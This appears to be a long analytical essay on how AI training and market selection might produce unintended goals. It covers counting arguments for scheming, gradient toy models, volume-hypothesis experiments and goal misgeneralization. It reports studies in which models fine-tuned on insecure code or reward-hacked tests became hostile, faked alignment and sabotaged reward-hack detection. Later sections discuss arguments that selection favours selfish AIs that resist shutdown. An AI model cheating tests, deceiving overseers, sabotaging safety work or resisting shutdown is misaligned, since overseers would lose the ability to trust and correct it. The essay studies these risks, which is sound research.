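For instance, if an agent reaches the coin by running toward the wall, the reward strengthens that behavior. The argument depends on which computations the model actually has rather than on a count of possible goals, so the source of variation is part of the explanation.

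The weak point is the claim that an update strengthens the computation that produced the action. We can check this claim with the chain rule of calculus. Under that rule, when one calculation feeds into another, the slope of the whole is the product of the slopes of the parts.

Take a small network with two pathways. One carries the direction of the coin, *x*₁, and the other the direction of the wall, *x*₂, with 1 for right and −1 for left. Each signal passes through two weights, and the network adds the results:

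*y* = *v*₁*w*₁*x*₁ + *v*₂*w*₂*x*₂

The agent goes right if *y* is positive and left if it is negative. In training, the coin and the wall are both on the right, and the correct output is 1. If the loss is half the squared error, the slopes for the coin pathway are

slope for *w*₁ = (*y* − 1) × *v*₁ × *x*₁

slope for *v*₁ = (*y* − 1) × *w*₁ × *x*₁

Both multiply the error at the output, *y* − 1, by something inside the network. The slope for each weight depends on the other weight in its pathway.

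Now compare a network that relies mostly on the coin with one that relies mostly on the wall, using a learning rate of 0.1.

| | Coin network | Wall network |
|---|---|---|
| Both coin weights (*w*₁ and *v*₁) | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Both wall weights (*w*₂ and *v*₂) | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Output in training | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Error | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Change in each coin weight | +0.035 | +0.005 |
| Change in each wall weight | +0.005 | +0.035 |
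| Output at the end of training | 1 | 1 |
| Output if the coin then moves to the left | −0.96 | +0.96 |

The two networks have the same outputs and errors, but their updates differ. Every update multiplies all four weights in a network by the same factor, so the stronger pathway stays stronger and supplies 98% of the output by the end of training. The coin network then follows the coin to the left, and the wall network goes right.

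Every slope contains the error as a factor, so once the error is zero, every slope is zero and neither network changes any further. In this example, the starting weights determine which of the two networks we get, rather than the loss. Policy gradient works the same way, except that the signal at the output depends on the reward and the probability of the chosen action. Two agents that take the same action with the same probability and earn the same reward get the same signal, which then acts on different internals.

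The example so far supports the reinforcement argument, but a small change shows where the argument is too simple. Suppose the coin network has *w*₂ = 0.7 and *v*₂ = 0. It now picks up the direction of the wall strongly, but the wall has no effect on the action. The slope for *v*₂ is still as steep as the slope for *v*₁, so the next update connects the wall to the output. Gradient descent strengthens whatever would have reduced the error, including signals the network had but wasn't using. If *w*₂ and *v*₂ are both zero, however, both slopes are zero and the pathway never develops.

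Hubinger and colleagues also argue that a part of a network that is useful only in combination with others tends to develop late, because training adjusts each part given the current state of all the others. A model that pursues a proxy has to learn only how its actions affect the proxy, while one that pursues the training objective itself may also have to learn how the proxy affects the objective. They therefore expect some models to become good at pursuing proxies first and perhaps to move closer to the training objective later. If the error reaches zero before a model does so, the loss will not move it any closer.

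### What each argument needs

Between them, the arguments draw on four assumptions about training.

| Assumption | Evolution analogy | Strict counting argument | Reinforcement argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training can produce models with different goals | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Only behaviour in training affects what training keeps | Needed, at least roughly | Needed, at least roughly | Not needed |
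| Variation has no bias toward particular goals | Not needed | Needed | Not needed |
| Among goals that do equally well, the most numerous kind wins | Not needed | Needed | Not needed |

All three arguments are compatible with updates directed toward the training objective. An update can lower the loss as steeply as possible without determining whether the agent pursues the coin or the wall.

To turn counts of models into probabilities, the strict counting argument must assume that all models that score equally well are equally likely. This is something like randomness, but in a much stronger sense than the biologists' one, which allows heavy biases toward some outcomes. Training could be random in the biologists' sense with respect to the developers' intended goal and still lead to the same unintended goal nearly every time. The strict argument's assumption fails in the two-pathway example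 because the starting weights make one goal far more likely than the other.

The hazy version assumes less, because it is compatible with strong biases as long as we don't know that they work against scheming. Evidence about the biases could therefore defeat the argument or make it much stronger.

The assumption about behaviour holds only approximately. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the assumption with a button that turns on a lamp after ten seconds. If the reward depends on the lamp, an agent that wants to press buttons and one that wants light will behave identically as long as there is no other way to turn on the lamp. Because of the delay, the environment contains enough information to show that the reward comes from the lamp, but selection on behaviour does not use that information to tell the two goals apart.

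Weight decay, however, acts on a network's internals. Suppose the wall in the two-pathway network is easier to see than the coin, with a signal of 2 instead of 1. The wall pathway can then produce the right output with smaller weights. The coin network already has almost no error, but a little weight decay would slowly shift it toward the wall. Carlsmith calls such influences, which act on top of reward, "extra criteria". Hubinger and colleagues regard them as a very coarse form of selection on internals.

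Extra criteria could also affect a schemer's goal. If a model behaves well in training for the sake of some distant goal, it behaves the same whether that goal is paperclips or staples, so the loss provides no gradient to hold the goal in place. Carlsmith mentions the possibility that the model's goal would "float around" among goals that all lead to scheming. That would undermine scheming as a way for a model to protect its particular goal.

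### Does selection produce goals at all?

All three arguments assume that training can produce a model with goals. Some writers warn against inferring one kind of optimisation from another too quickly. In selected optimisation, something achieves a result because a process kept what worked, as when bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic. In predictive optimisation, something achieves a result by working out what its actions will lead to, as when a hacker looks for a way into a secure system. The hacker can try another way in if the first one fails, but the bacteria have no plan, and their resistance may be useless against a different drug.

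Training that selects for behavior can produce a system that plans by predicting outcomes, as evolution did with human brains. But natural selection also produced plants, which don't plan. An agent that does well at a video game might have learned a large set of reflexes, in which case it might stop pursuing its apparent goal in an unfamiliar level. The evolution analogy doesn't establish how often selection produces planners, and Hubinger and colleagues say that the conditions under which it does are poorly understood.

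Even a system that searches for good plans may not pursue its internal objective as we would expect. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital program that uses a language model to generate many treatment plans and a classifier to estimate how likely each is to lead to a lawsuit, then picks the plan with the lowest estimate. If it considers enough plans, they expect it to find one that fools the classifier, such as endlessly cleaning the operating room and never operating. They don't expect it to blackmail people to prevent lawsuits. But this program can choose only from plans the language model generates, and a system that builds its own plans step by step might behave differently.

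Belrose and Pope go further and argue that talk of goals is only a way of describing patterns in behaviour. They take an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who asked whether a frog snaps at flies or at small black dots. Where nearly all the black dots are flies, natural selection can't favour one target over the other. Fodor took this as a problem for the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope think there is no further fact about what the frog is aiming at, and that evolution only has to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet.

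This matters to the counting argument because the philosopher Michael Huemer has suggested applying the principle of indifference only to the most fundamental variables in an explanation. Counting goals might be legitimate if a model had a separate slot for its goal and the content of that slot explained everything the model did. But if the model's behaviour is more fundamental and the goal is our summary of it, counting goals makes no more sense than counting rules for addition.

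Even if we accept much of this, we can still ask what the frog would do if someone threw small black pellets at it. A frog that eats the pellets behaves differently from one that ignores them, whether or not either has anything in its brain that we would call a goal. The same is true of an agent that goes to the coin and one that goes to the wall. Safety depends on whether the situations a model is likely to encounter after training resemble those it encountered during training.

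### When biased variation explains the outcome

Biologists have a similar disagreement about how much selection explains. Stoltzfus (2017), in *Why we don't want another "Synthesis"*, says the founders of the Modern Synthesis compared selection to a sculptor and variation to clay, which doesn't determine the shape of the statue. The comparison works only if variation is plentiful and has no preferred direction, so that selection can push a population any way that conditions favour. The founders believed that natural populations already contain a large store of variants, which sexual reproduction keeps recombining. Adaptation then wouldn't have to wait for new mutations, and it would hardly matter which mutations occurred most often.

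In the 1960s biochemists began comparing the same protein in different species. The differences looked like a series of single replacements, each of which began as one new mutation. According to Stoltzfus, there was no theory at the time that related the rate of this kind of evolution directly to the rate of mutation. Models published in 1969 supplied one:

rate of replacement = rate at which new mutations arise × chance that each one spreads to the whole population

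Suppose two mutations would both help an organism. Mutation A arises ten times as often as mutation B but is half as likely to spread once it arises. The odds that A takes over first are 10 × ½, or five to one. If both variants had been common in a large population from the start, B would almost certainly have taken over. Selection explains why a helpful mutation spread instead of a harmful one, but we also need the mutation rates to explain why it was A. This is why biologists who emphasise mutation bias attribute less of the outcome to selection.

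In the coin game, heading for the coin and heading for the wall earn the same reward, so reward explains why the finished agent reaches the right-hand end so reliably but not which of the two it is heading for. That depends on other factors, such as the starting weights, how easy each object is to see, or what the model learned in earlier training.

A language model that has learned from human writing starts reinforcement learning with some human-like motives already common in its behaviour. This bias can be harmless or dangerous, because those motives may include both kindness and a desire for power. If an unwanted motive starts out rarer than its rival but earns slightly more reward, selection can favour it while the bias favours the rival, and the result depends on the size of each effect. For example, a motive that starts a thousand times rarer than its rival becomes equally common after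 about 700 updates if its odds relative to the rival grow by 1% at each update.

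## Does the way a network is searched for change what it learns?

The strict counting argument treats training as a random draw from all the models that score well. Researchers can make that draw with a small enough network by repeatedly choosing all its weights at random until it gets every training example right, a method called "guess and check". If the networks found this way resemble gradient-trained ones, the search method has little effect on what a network learns.

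The volume hypothesis holds that, among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that also do well on new data occupy far more volume than those that do badly. Gradient descent would then generalise well mainly because good settings take up most of the space, rather than because of how it searches.

### What agreement would mean

In one simple case, the two methods agree exactly. Suppose an agent's output is *a* + 2*b*, where *a* is its weight on the coin's direction, *b* is its weight on the wall's direction, and the factor of 2 reflects that the wall is twice as easy to see. In training, the coin and the wall are both on the right, and the output should be 1. An agent with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 produces this output by following only the coin, and an agent with *a* = 0 and *b* = 0.5 produces it by following only the wall.

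Guess and check draws both weights from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and keeps the pairs whose output is almost exactly 1. If the coin then moves to the left, about 63% of these agents still go right. The figure is the same for gradient descent started from weights drawn from the same curve, because neither method changes the distribution of 2*a* − *b*. Each gradient descent update changes *a* and *b* in the ratio 1:2, which corrects *a* + 2*b* but leaves 2*a* − *b* unchanged. Guess and check selects pairs by *a* + 2*b*, which for this bell curve is independent of 2*a* − *b*.

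Counting weights gives the right odds here, while counting descriptions of goals ("coin" and "wall") would suggest 50%. The count also depends on the curve. With a standard deviation of 0.1, more than 99.9% of the agents go right, again by either method.

This match isn't guaranteed in a network with several layers, where the update to one weight depends on the others. If the search methods give different results, the choice of method biases what the network learns, and counting weight settings alone will give the wrong probabilities for those results.

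### The early comparisons, 2020 to 2024

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared the networks' individual answers as well as their accuracy. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units each, about 1.9 million weights in total, to tell even from odd digits in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten numerals. Each run used 10,000 images and stopped once the network classified all of them correctly. They then recorded how it labelled 100 new images, and repeated the training and labelling a million times from different starting weights.

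There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, ways to label 100 images as even or odd. A few dozen of these labelings accounted for 90% of the runs.

Guessing random weights and checking them could never produce a network that fit 10,000 images, so the team estimated what random weights would do with a Gaussian process, a mathematical description of random networks that becomes exact as the layers become infinitely wide. The same few dozen labellings dominated under both methods. Labellings that appeared under both accounted for 97.7% of the gradient-trained runs and 99.96% of the random samples, and a labelling's probability under one method was usually within a factor of ten of its probability under the other. The average error was 1.88% with gradient training and 1.61% with random sampling.

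An established theory of gradient descent, which assumes infinitely wide layers and infinitely small steps, did worse at predicting the gradient-trained runs. Its labellings covered only 65.8% of those runs.

Mingard and colleagues also found strong correlations on pictures of clothing, film reviews and radar data, and with several variants of SGD. They conclude that the architecture is the main source of inductive bias and the optimiser a secondary one. But all the tasks had two classes and test sets of 50 or 100 examples. The team also only approximated the results of random sampling, and could compare only labellings common enough to appear.

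Chiang, Ni and colleagues used actual random networks in their 2023 paper, *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*. Their guess-and-check tests included versions of LeNet, a small image classifier from the 1990s, and a task with 16 MNIST images from two classes. They also tried methods that improve the weights step by step without gradients, which worked with ten classes and up to 1,000 examples. They found that test accuracy was comparable to SGD's when there were few examples.

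Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced much of the similarity between SGD and guess and check to poor starting weights. They trained 2,000 LeNets on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. When they drew each starting weight uniformly from −1 to 1, as the earlier study had, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images and guess and check averaged 82.8%. With the smaller starting weights that practitioners normally use, SGD reached 96.3%, while guess and check hardly changed.

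Large starting weights hurt SGD because they produce large outputs. In a two-class task, the strength of an update depends on the margin *m* by which the correct class leads:

1/(1 + e^*m*)

The slope of the loss has size 0.38 at a margin of 0.5 and 0.00005 at a margin of 10. A network with large weights therefore almost stops learning as soon as it gets every training image right, even if some images are still close to the boundary between the classes. Guess and check is unaffected because in these networks multiplying a whole layer by ten makes the outputs ten times larger without changing which class scores highest.

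Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by guess and check. These networks already classified every training image correctly, but further training improved nearly all of them on new images. So the best solutions must have been rare among those that fit the training images, contrary to the volume hypothesis.

They then varied the size of the networks. Making a network wider helped SGD but made almost no difference to guess and check, so they attribute that benefit to the optimiser. Adding layers made guess and check worse and never helped SGD, which suggests that the effect of depth comes from the architecture. Guess and check limited them to two classes and at most 32 training images, because random guesses rarely get every label right. Tossing a coin for each label would get all 16 images right about once in 65,536 tries, and all 32 about once in four billion.

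### Does the difference shrink with more data?

Mingard and colleagues used thousands of examples and found agreement, while Peleg and Hein used a few dozen at most and found a large difference. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) tested the range in between, using 30, 300 and 600 images from ten classes. The networks had between 76,000 and 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1.

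Random guessing would still have been impractical, so they used the Wang–Landau algorithm, which physicists developed to count the states of a system at each energy. The algorithm moves randomly through the possible weights and keeps lowering the chance of returning to combinations of training and test accuracy that it has visited often. Once it visits all the combinations about equally, the amount by which it has lowered the chance of each one shows how common that combination is. Some of these counts took more than three weeks.

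The table gives the results for the basic network, compared with training on the full gradient. I calculated the last column from the reported accuracies.

| Dataset and number of training images | Random weights that fit | Gradient descent | Difference in points | Errors of random networks per gradient-descent error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| MNIST, 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 2.0 |
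| MNIST, 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 | 1.4 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient training generally diminishes as the data grow, which would reconcile the earlier studies. I think the evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. The gap in percentage points between any two methods shrinks as both approach 100% accuracy. Measured by errors, the random networks fell further behind on MNIST and caught up only on Fashion-MNIST. The difference from minibatch training also grew slightly between 300 and 600 images in three of six cases, though by less than the spread between runs.

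They also cite Yang, Zhang, Shang and Zhang (2026), who used larger training sets and a different way of estimating volumes. In many of their models, the most common kind of network that fit the training data generalised as well as a carefully trained one, or better. In one example, this advantage disappeared when the network was wide enough.

### Why random weights produce simple rules

Even at their worst, with 30 images from ten classes, the random networks scored about 30%, compared with 10% for guessing.

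*Neural Redshift* (2024) attributes this to how weights translate into behaviour. Most weight settings in a standard network produce simple functions, and a simple function that fits the training examples tends to fit new ones. In the paper's experiments, the results of Chiang and colleagues held with a different loss function but not with an architecture built to lack this preference for simplicity.

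Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove a version of this. Suppose a small network of width *w* and depth *d* would explain the data, and we draw weights at random for a much larger one, of width *W* and depth *D*, until it fits *n* examples. With high probability, its error rate on new examples from the same source is at most about

*wdWD*/*n*

if we leave out constants and logarithms. The proof counts the ways of hiding the small network inside the large one. As with the free binary digits in the addition example, whatever a simple solution leaves undetermined multiplies its near-copies.

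The number of examples needed grows with *wdWD*, not with the number of weights. For a small network of width 10 and depth 3 inside one of width 1,000 and depth 10, *wdWD* is 300,000, while the large network has about ten million weights. Madhow and Wang call their random draw the "dumbest possible" learning rule, and nobody could carry it out at this size.

Theory and experiment don't yet agree on how a network's size affects generalisation under guess and check. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that in matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a network, guess and check generalises worse as width increases and better as depth increases. Peleg and Hein found that width had no effect and that depth was harmful. Pakman and colleagues found that width helped in most cases and that depth had mixed effects. Claims about which architectures make good solutions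 common may therefore hold only for the tasks they are based on.

For arguments about goals, the more serious limit is that Madhow and Wang's theorem covers only new examples from the same source as the training data. In the coin game, a small network that finds the coin and a small network that heads for the wall both do well on the training levels, and each has many near-copies. The theorem implies that an agent picked at random from those that fit the training levels will probably do well on more levels of the same kind, but it doesn't cover levels with the coin in the middle.

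### From image classifiers to language models

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimate that the chance of drawing a network that behaves almost exactly like Pythia 31M, a tiny language model, is about one in 10^360,000,000. Drawing weights at random is therefore not a practical way to study language models. The volume hypothesis concerns how common good solutions are relative to bad ones that fit equally well, so the small probability doesn't refute it. When they tested this comparison, overfitted networks occupied smaller regions of weight space than networks that generalised.

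Scherlis and Belrose distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which the chance of ending at a particular setting of the weights is proportional to

(chance of drawing it at the start) × e^(−loss)

They think this is probably false for real networks and favour weaker versions, in which training is roughly fair between separate low-loss regions but not within each one. Nora Belrose takes counting weights seriously even though she also co-wrote the essay against arguments that count goals.

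Small image tasks differ from language models in other ways too. The image networks fit every training example perfectly, whereas a language model in pretraining is often trained on each text only once and never fits it exactly. Many arguments about goals also concern reinforcement learning, which starts from weights that already contain a great deal of knowledge. The relevant count for that stage is therefore how common each behaviour is near the pretrained weights, rather than among random weights.

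In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made up to 5,000 copies of a pretrained language model and added random noise to all the weights of each. They scored the copies on a small set of problems, then combined the best 50 copies' answers to new problems by vote. On models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, this random search mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning and an evolution strategy given the same amount of computation for training. A larger share of the random changes helped in larger models, and the changes that helped most on one task tended to hurt on others.

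A toy experiment by Gan and Isola suggests why pretraining matters. They trained a small network to continue curves, then perturbed its weights. Without pretraining, small perturbations hardly changed its predictions. After pretraining on several kinds of curve, the perturbations produced many different continuations, some of which fitted a new test curve well. The noise was the same in both cases and unrelated to the test curve, so pretraining had changed what random variation could produce.

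The results on language models may say less about weights than they first seemed to. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains, then left the weights alone and added a fixed random preference for some words over others to each copy's output. Here are some of their results for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a model with seven billion weights:

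| Method | Countdown | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, one answer | 66.6% | 63.3% |
| Noise in the weights, best 50 copies vote | 91.7% | 80.7% |
| Noise in the output only, best 50 copies vote | 90.7% | 81.3% |
| Original model, 50 sampled answers vote | 92.1% | 77.7% |

Most of the gain on a strong model, then, comes from producing varied answers and taking a vote, while choosing the best copies matters more on weaker models. Dufour and colleagues don't rule out that useful solutions are common near pretrained weights, but these gains are no longer good evidence for it. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) gives that idea more support. It repeats the random search on 18 models and finds that the search succeeds for behaviours that occupy wider regions of weight space.

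Equal accuracy doesn't show that two methods produced the same model. Evolution strategies and GRPO reach similar scores on Countdown but change the weights by very different amounts. Comparing the models' answers one by one, as Mingard did, would be more informative, particularly on inputs not covered in training.

### The coin experiments

Langosco and colleagues tested agents on such inputs in their 2021 coin experiment. They trained the agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested them on levels where it was in a random accessible place. The agents tended to run past the coin to the end of the level. In a similar test, an agent that had learned to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere.

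An agent that runs right will often collect the coin by accident. *CoinRun* reports that a standard agent, trained on 100,000 levels, got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The extra 3.63 points could easily come from having learned to avoid monsters and lava, so the standard agent's score need not indicate partial success.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the result and varied the training levels. Varying the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to learn to fetch coins anywhere. Langosco and colleagues likewise found that moving the coin in a larger share of the training levels made agents miss it less often.

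In that training, the agents would also have earned full reward with the rule "fetch the coin if it is in the last fifth of the level, and otherwise run to the end", but they learned the simpler rule, "fetch the coin". When the coin was always at the wall, "run right" was simpler still, and the agents learned that instead. Both results fit a strong bias toward simple behaviour, which leads to the intended goal only if no simpler rule earns the same reward.

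These are old experiments with small networks that learned only from the game. A language model has already learned what coins are and what a developer probably wants, so its simplest rule might be quite different.

### Same answers, different prompts

Recent experiments on language models keep the trained behaviour nearly fixed and change how the training data present it. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers with undisclosed security holes. Afterwards it gave harmful or hostile replies to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. When the requests in the training data said that the insecure code was for a security class, the model learned to write such code without becoming hostile.

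*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) uses this effect. Before training on data with an unwanted trait, the researchers add an instruction that asks for the trait, and they leave it out at test time. In a toy example, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. After training with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model wrote in capitals at test time but still answered in English.

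The proposed explanation is that the instruction makes the update smaller. Suppose a model chooses between a secure and an insecure answer, and training raises the probability of the insecure one. The force on the model's output is proportional to one minus that probability. This factor is 0.99 if the model writes insecure code 1% of the time, but 0.4 if an instruction to be evil has already raised the rate to 60%. Part of the change can then also become tied to the instruction instead of to the model's behaviour in general.

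The trait remained, but training had made it depend on context, and prompts other than the training instruction could trigger it. Models trained on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" showed no broad misalignment without a system prompt, or with one that called for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The prompt "You are evil" easily brought the misalignment back. "You write insecure code" and even "You write secure code" also did so to some degree.

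In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported a version with real reinforcement learning in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues). They took a pretrained model, taught it about ways to cheat on coding tests, and trained it on coding environments where those cheats worked, taken from Anthropic's production training. One such cheat is a command that ends the program early so that the tests appear to pass.

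The model learned to cheat, and its behaviour got worse in ways that earned no reward. It reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to be aligned. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work about 12% of the time. After safety training on ordinary conversations, it behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved as an agent.

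The researchers then changed one line in the training prompt to present cheating as acceptable. The model cheated in more than 99% of cases, but the broader misalignment fell by 75% to 90%. So the amount of cheating doesn't by itself determine what else the model learns. Plausibly, in the text the model had learned from, cheating tends to go with other untrustworthy behavior when it is against instructions but not when it is permitted.

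The researchers chose environments the model could exploit and told it how, so these figures don't show how often ordinary training has the same effect.

### How the selection arguments fare

*Training can produce models with different goals.* This assumption still holds. Changing where the coin appeared produced agents that sought the coin instead of the wall, and changing one line produced models that cheated equally often but differed greatly in how hostile they were. These are goals in the behavioural sense. None of the experiments shows that training produced a lasting, long-term goal of the kind a schemer would need.

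*Only behaviour in training affects what training keeps.* The results with prompts are compatible with this assumption because the prompt is part of the situation. "Cheat when told that it is fine" and "cheat although nobody allowed it" are different behaviours, even if the code is identical. Peleg and Hein's test challenges the assumption more strongly. Their random networks already classified every training image correctly, but SGD still replaced them with others because the loss kept falling as the margins grew. Training therefore responds to the margins as well as to which answers are right, but both are properties of the network's outputs.

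The assumption that *variation has no bias toward particular goals* is the least supported of the four. A few dozen labellings out of 10³⁰ dominated Mingard's results, and three separate teams trained coin agents that ran to the right. Such agreement would be very unlikely if training picked evenly among all the rules that fit the training data. This counts against the strict counting argument but is only mildly reassuring, because the same kind of bias produced the agents that ignored the coin and, it seems, the coding model that turned to sabotage.

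One assumption is that, among goals that perform equally well, training finds the most numerous kind. If we count weight settings, this is a fair first approximation for small image classifiers with plenty of data, but a poor one when the data leave much undecided. It may also be poor for goals. If the coin is always at the wall, a million more training levels would help determine how an agent jumps, but not whether it is heading for the coin or the wall. The two search methods might therefore keep producing different goals however long training lasted.

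None of the sampling experiments looked at whether the search method changes the goals a network learns, but a coin game on a small grid could be used to test this. The game would need only a tiny network, so researchers could draw weights at random until they had agents that collected the coin in every training level. They could then move the coin and check whether these agents go to its new position as often as gradient-trained agents do.

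## If AI systems are designed, can natural selection still shape their goals?

The selection arguments so far concern a single network in training, but selection can also act on finished systems. Companies release many systems, customers adopt some and ignore others, and developers reuse what worked when they build new ones. Even if people direct every change inside each system, this competition could favour some goals over others.

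### Why competition might favour selfish systems

The AI safety researcher Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition will favour selfish systems. By selfish behaviour he means behaviour that helps a system's own information (its code, weights or design) to spread, often at the expense of others. It needs no selfish intent. A lion that kills another male's cubs is selfish in this sense, though it knows nothing about genes. The argument runs roughly like this:

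1. AI systems will vary, because companies, armies and individuals want different things from them.
2. New systems will resemble old ones, because developers reuse code, data and designs.
3. Some systems will spread more than others.
4. Lewontin's conditions therefore hold, and natural selection will act on AI systems.
5. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. Animals also cooperate, but mostly with relatives or with those who can return a favour, and humans will be neither to far more capable AIs.
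6. Competition between companies and between countries will make it hard for people to override this selection.
7. The most influential AI systems will therefore probably be selfish.

For example, one company might tell its AI agent never to break the law, while a rival tells its agent not to get caught. The rival's agent has more options, so it will tend to earn more, and other companies will copy it. Similarly, an agent that has become part of a firm's daily operations is harder to switch off than a standalone one, so it is more likely to still be running a year later.

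Hendrycks doesn't discuss whether the variation has to be random. Most of his examples involve design, such as users who customise an agent or agents that build better agents. Lewontin's conditions allow designed variation of this kind.

He states the conditions more precisely in an appendix, following Godfrey-Smith. A trait must vary, it must help cause differences in how much information individuals leave behind, and later versions must retain the variation "without developmental bias". This last phrase rules out a consistent shift in the trait from one version to the next. Designers could easily cause such a shift, for instance by making every new release easier to switch off.

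### Darwinian spaces and domestication

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but deny that selfishness follows. They rely on the Darwinian space, an idea from Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book, in which each dimension measures one respect in which a process can resemble textbook natural selection. Wild animals with plenty of heritable variation are a paradigmatic case, while most computer viruses are a marginal one because they reproduce but have no source of new variation.

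| Dimension | Paradigmatic natural selection | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Undirected mutation and recombination | Partly the choices of engineers who can predict some of the effects |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Sometimes a complete redesign |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | Also from rival lines, when companies borrow each other's ideas |
| Selection | Blind | Largely the decisions of people |

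The philosophers Boudry and Friederich think the most important difference between AI development and natural selection is that intelligent agents direct AI development. In their view, the agents' control over selection matters more than their control over variation, since a breeder can produce gentle dogs by selecting among random mutations.

Critics accuse Hendrycks of changing the meaning of "natural selection" partway through his argument. He uses Lewontin's minimal definition, which also covers dog breeding, to show that natural selection applies to AI. But his evidence that it produces selfishness comes mainly from lions, cuckoos and parasites, which evolved without anyone choosing which of them would breed. Dogs meet Lewontin's conditions as well as lions do, yet many breeds are meek and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or didn't let them breed.

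Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that standard, today's AI systems are domesticated, since people decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw. This doesn't make them safe, since breeders have produced fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. Boudry and Friederich claim only that a domesticated system has no general tendency to become selfish.

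They concede that this could change if AI systems "go feral", copying themselves without human supervision and competing for computing power and money. They would then expect selection to produce systems that strive to survive and resist being turned off, given a source of variation and enough generations.

However, they also suggest that intelligent systems outside human control might plan their own evolution, so it still wouldn't be blind. This is true of a single system with no rivals. If there are several, each can plan its own changes, but nobody chooses which of them will spread. Hendrycks expects that among AIs that can rewrite their own values, those that value spreading above everything else will displace the others, which foresight would only help them do.

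### Who chooses in a competitive market?

Hendrycks anticipates the comparison with breeding and sets aside the distinction between artificial and natural selection, because people under competitive pressure choose whatever keeps them competitive. A manager who adopts a ruthless agent only because rival firms have done so is formally the breeder, but competition has determined the choice.

He supports this with the history of AI. The chess program Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, followed rules that people could inspect. Its successors learn for themselves and perform better, but their developers understand them less. He argues that developers gave up that understanding because they were competing on performance.

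Boudry and Friederich reply that competition has made other dangerous technologies safer. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and the security failures behind the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become much safer, partly because regulators demanded it. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI has more uses than a reactor and that its makers understand it less well, but breeders also selected traits deliberately without knowing about DNA.

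The aviation example shows that competition doesn't have to erode safety, but it depends on failures that everyone can see. Passengers hear about a crash, but a firm may never discover that its AI agent misled it, and buyers can base their choice only on what they notice. So it isn't enough to know that people choose the systems. We also need to know which traits make a system more likely to be chosen, including traits the buyer never wanted.

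The word "selfish" also has two meanings in this debate. Hendrycks applies it to an AI that automates a job and leaves someone unemployed, and to technology that makes its users addicted. Competition could easily favour AI that is selfish in this sense, as it has favoured addictive cigarettes. Boudry and Friederich reserve the word for systems that have their own continued existence as an unconditional goal. A chatbot that people find hard to give up needn't have that goal. Evidence that competition favours the first kind of selfishness is therefore only weak evidence that it will produce the second.

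### Breeders, ecosystems and the speed of evolution

In April 2026 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published a further warning, by two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, consider AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. They distinguish two kinds of scenario:

- In a breeder scenario, people set the standard of fitness and control reproduction.
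- In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises in an open environment without that control.

One example of an ecosystem is Tierra, a computer simulation in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Nobody scores the programs, but parasites still evolved, as did programs that exploit the parasites. Tierra is safe because it runs in a closed environment.

An AI population could evolve much faster than a biological one. According to a press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, evolvable AI could inherit acquired traits and improve by design instead of waiting for useful random mutations. A copy of a trained network, for instance, has everything the original learned. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this with bacteria that pick up resistance genes from unrelated bacteria. A language model might identify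 the abilities it needs to survive, find suitable code and add it to itself. That would be directed variation by Merlin's standard, and close to what mutational Lamarckism claimed for organisms.

Designing variation shortens the search without changing what selection favors. Suppose one random change in 10,000 helps a system to spread, compared with one designed change in ten. The first helpful change then takes about 10,000 tries on average with random variation and about ten with design. If selection favors systems that avoid deletion, designed variation will produce them sooner, so it isn't safer just because someone understands it.

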